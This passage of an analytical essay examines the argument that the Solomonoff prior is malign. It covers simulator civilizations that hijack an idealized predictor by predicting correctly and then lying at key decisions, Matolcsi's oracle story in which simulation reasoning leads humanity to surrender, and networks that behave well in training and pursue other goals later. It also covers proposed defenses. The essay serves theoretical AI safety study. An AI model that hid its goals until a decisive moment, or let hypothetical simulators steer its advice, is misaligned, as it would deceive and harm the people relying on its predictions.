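The argument is consistent with the bound on M's errors. M's total log loss on the camera data is at most about 300 bits, the length of the honest program. By the time only the two programs in the table still matter, M has given the data so far a probability of about 2⁻²⁸⁰, so it has already lost about 280 bits. Hostile programs can therefore cause at most about 20 more bits of loss. That is enough for one wrong prediction made with million-to-one confidence, or 20 wrong predictions at even odds, and each false bit rules out the program that printed it.

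But the bound does not limit when errors happen, so the inhabitants can predict correctly for centuries and then use their whole advantage on a single decision. The bound also assumes a computable source. If people act on M's predictions, what the camera records next depends on M, which is uncomputable, so the bound may not apply.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) quotes a version by Wei Dai in which the inhabitants run a trillion simulations of our world. If each simulation is about as easy to describe as the real world, together they have a trillion times the real world's weight, and the limit on further loss rises to about 40 bits. Dai adds that the inhabitants could stop each simulation soon after interfering with it and start another from an untouched copy, so they would never run out of simulations.

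Cole Wyeth replies that a program for such a simulation must also specify the moment of interference. Only about a million descriptions are shorter than 20 bits, so at most about a million moments can have a description that short. M must therefore eventually learn that interference is rare. This is correct, but as Wyeth acknowledges, the learning could take many years, and the moments that people consider important may be among the easiest to describe.

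### Could the inhabitants carry out the plan?

A program that makes correct predictions and then starts making false ones seems to need an extra rule for when to switch, just as a program that predicts AIXI's death needs a rule for when its percepts end. Xu answers that the program doesn't have to include this rule, because its inhabitants decide to lie for their own reasons, which follow from the physics the program already contains.

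It is harder to explain how the inhabitants would know where to display their bits. Nothing they can observe shows which part of their universe the program prints, or whether it prints anything. Even a small machine with ten internal states can have 3⁸⁰ output rules, and specifying one takes about 127 bits. Christiano again argues by comparison that very few output rules happen to record a particular camera on Earth, while the inhabitants can deliberately prepare bits for many rules at once. He is probably right that this gives them an advantage over someone who installed a camera without thinking about M. But they would have to keep putting resources into the project without ever being able to see a sign of success.

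The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different difficulty in 2024. The inhabitants could influence M, but they could not work out how people use it, because they live in a computable universe and so cannot compute M or simulate anyone who uses it exactly. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but they could not influence that approximation, because such people would prefer fast programs and a program that simulates a whole universe is extremely slow.

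One reply is that influence does not require an exact simulation. One of ten expert advisers to a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government, and the inhabitants might similarly reason about M in general terms. nostalgebraist answered that a slightly wrong estimate of M's predictions could lead to completely different behavior, because M's predictions depend on what the inhabitants do, which in turn depends on their estimate.

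The objection identifies a real gap, but only in part of the plan. If our universe is computable, the inhabitants can calculate what the camera records before anyone uses M, and they don't need to know anything about M to do so. They need to understand M only to choose a target and a useful lie. Nobody has shown whether a computable reasoner can do this well enough.

Another obstacle is that the inhabitants could use the same computing power for things they value. Xu replies that they need to do the research only once and can use the results on many universes.

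Different groups of inhabitants might also want opposite things, so that their influence cancels out. Xu doubts this because weights fall so quickly with program length that one simple universe may dominate any given decision. If 100 groups had equal weight, each could interfere in a decision with probability 1 percent and leave the rest to the others, though they would have to cooperate without any contact.

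### Is it a mistake to expect a simulation?

If many civilizations do simulate people at important moments, the weight M gives that possibility may be justified. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) makes this case without using M. In Matolcsi's story, humanity asks an honest, superintelligent oracle whether to fight an alien civilization or give in to its demands. The oracle has to predict whether the president will approve of the decision ten years later.

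The evidence favors war over surrender. But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at such a moment takes little compute, so most oracles in its position are probably in simulations. It also concludes that the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. The simulators would therefore show a president who is satisfied after a surrender and unhappy after a war. The oracle predicts that the president will approve of surrender, and humanity surrenders. In this version the simulators succeed by running many simulations, rather than by being easy to describe as in Christiano's.

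Matolcsi thinks people in the story went wrong mainly by asking for a probability when they cared about expected value. Suppose there is a 99.9 percent chance that they are in a simulation, but their decision has a million times as much effect if they are not. The real case has a weight of 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, against about 1 for the simulated case. They should act as though the world is real, even though they are probably in a simulation.

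This is good advice for people who care about consequences outside their own experience, but it doesn't help AIXI, which maximizes its own reward and values a reward of 1 equally in a simulation and in the real world. Simulators who control AIXI's reward could therefore influence it just by being probable enough.

Vanessa Kosoy, in a review published with Xu's essay, also thinks M's details are not essential. In her view, the attack works on any agent that prefers simple explanations, can reason well about which civilizations are likely to exist, and has "cartesian" hypotheses, which refer directly to the agent's own observations. Such an agent has to explain both how the world works and why it sees the world from one particular viewpoint. Ordinary physics explains how the world works but needs many extra bits to specify the viewpoint. The simulation hypothesis explains the viewpoint easily,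 because simulators would have a reason to choose that of an important decision-maker.

In Kosoy's illustration, seven wizards summon a powerful being to save their world. The being understands the world's physics but wonders why it is itself rather than a milkmaid, and concludes that someone is simulating it. A milkmaid would find the same argument much less convincing, since nobody has a reason to target her. An AI and the people it serves could therefore reach different conclusions about the same world, even if both reasoned carefully.

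### Why Wyeth partly changed his mind

Wyeth used to think that M handles the evidence properly. He reasoned that if M gives a high probability to being in a simulation, then people should too, and there is no attack. In April 2025 he reported that he had partly changed his mind after discussions with Kosoy, Sam Eisenstat and others at a conference.

He found the argument persuasive because M does not account for the fact that someone has to compute its predictions. People know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, and probably a brain or a computer, but this knowledge is not built into M. Under M, the data could just as well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so the honest program needs extra bits to specify that they come from a sensor attached to a thinking machine. The hostile program avoids most of these extra bits, because its inhabitants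 only target decision-makers.

Suppose this accounts for 50 of the honest program's 300 bits. A predictor that took its own existence for granted would not count those bits, so the honest program would be shorter than the hostile one, at 250 bits to 280. M counts them even though they encode an obvious fact, and so it favors the hostile program by 20 bits. This is the best reason to regard the effect as an error in M and not as ordinary caution about simulations. It also connects the argument to the anvil problem, since in both cases the trouble comes from hypotheses that leave out the reasoner.

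Wyeth still guesses that M is probably not malign in practice. The argument requires a simple universe that produces intelligent life fairly early and has a lot of computing power to spare. Its inhabitants must also care a great deal about universes they can never visit, which Wyeth suspects may be a philosophical mistake. He compares the argument to telling someone that being conscious rather than a rock is unlikely, so a conscious creator must have made them and they had better do what it wants. He once thought M would give such reasoning no weight, but now thinks M would give it more weight than people should.

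### Proposed remedies

Speed priors are an obvious candidate for a fix, since hostile programs do an enormous amount of computing. Suppose the inhabitants' universe uses one step in a trillion to simulate ours. The hostile program then takes a trillion times as long as the honest one. A prior that halves a program's weight whenever its running time doubles adds a penalty of about 40 bits for this. In the example, that raises the hostile program's total to 320 bits, compared with 300 for the honest one.

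But the hostile program might be the faster one if its inhabitants' universe were small. The honest program simulates every particle in our universe, while the inhabitants could use approximations that predict the camera just as well. Xu also cites Evan Hubinger's argument that fast programs can be malign. A program may save time overall by using the first adequate predictor it finds instead of searching for the fastest, and that predictor may have goals of its own.

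A more direct remedy is to tell the predictor where its data come from. Given the camera's location, the honest program would no longer need 200 bits to specify it. The inhabitants could use the same information to find their target, which would save them 140 bits. The honest program would then total 100 bits and theirs 140, so the honest program would have about a trillion times as much weight.

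It is hard to state the location in a form that any program can use, because coordinates make sense only within a particular physical theory. Finding the apricot in an agent's model raises the same difficulty. Kosoy argues that a robust defense probably has to replace hypotheses about the agent's observations with hypotheses about the world as a whole.

Xu discusses making the reference machine depend on precise historical details that would be hard to simulate. Inhabitants who could not predict the machine would lose the advantage of looking for users whose machine favors them, which Xu estimates at 20 to 30 bits. This approach fails if some universe has enough computing power to reconstruct the history, or if groups that favor different machines can coordinate.

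A reader of Wyeth's post suggested that an agent could defend itself by adopting a policy of never giving in to simulators. Another reader replied that nothing marks a hypothesis as hostile. The agent just believes that most of its options will turn out terribly, and it has to base its decisions on some beliefs. Such a policy could deter simulators who can predict it, but only if the agent can tell which of its beliefs to distrust.

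### Does the argument reach real systems?

Charlie Steiner concluded in 2022 that the prior is malign but that this is "not a big deal". He started with the intuition that there are too few simple universes to manipulate so many complicated ones, then compared rough estimates of program lengths. Xu and Matolcsi also doubt that the problem matters much in practice, at least for now. Nobody can run M, and Matolcsi points out that a truthful oracle is hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons.

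Results about M also do not automatically apply to methods people can run. Neth argued this about convergence in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022). An approximation of M may include the hostile programs, the honest one, both or neither.

Readers of Wyeth's post discussed one approximation, a mixture of all programs up to some fixed length and running time, which has an error bound like M's against every program within those limits. Any realistic time limit would rule out programs that simulate the evolution of a civilization, but also exact simulations of our universe. The remaining programs would be shortcuts, and one of them might contain a fast reasoner with its own goals. One reader thought the error bound was enough protection. Another correctly objected that such a reasoner could wait as long as it liked before making a false prediction, and offered to pay perhaps $400 for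 a convincing explanation of why the bound rules this out.

In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano extends the concern to neural networks. He argues that fitting a network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes networks need more data and generalize in ways people would not endorse. He considers this a safety problem, even though safe and unsafe systems would both be built from networks and so might seem equally affected.

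The original argument gives this extension little support because it depends on programs that can run long enough for civilizations to evolve and study other universes, and no neural network does nearly that much computing. A network could still learn an internal process that predicts well during training and pursues some other goal later. The likelihood of this depends on the network's architecture, training data and training method, none of which appear in the argument about M.
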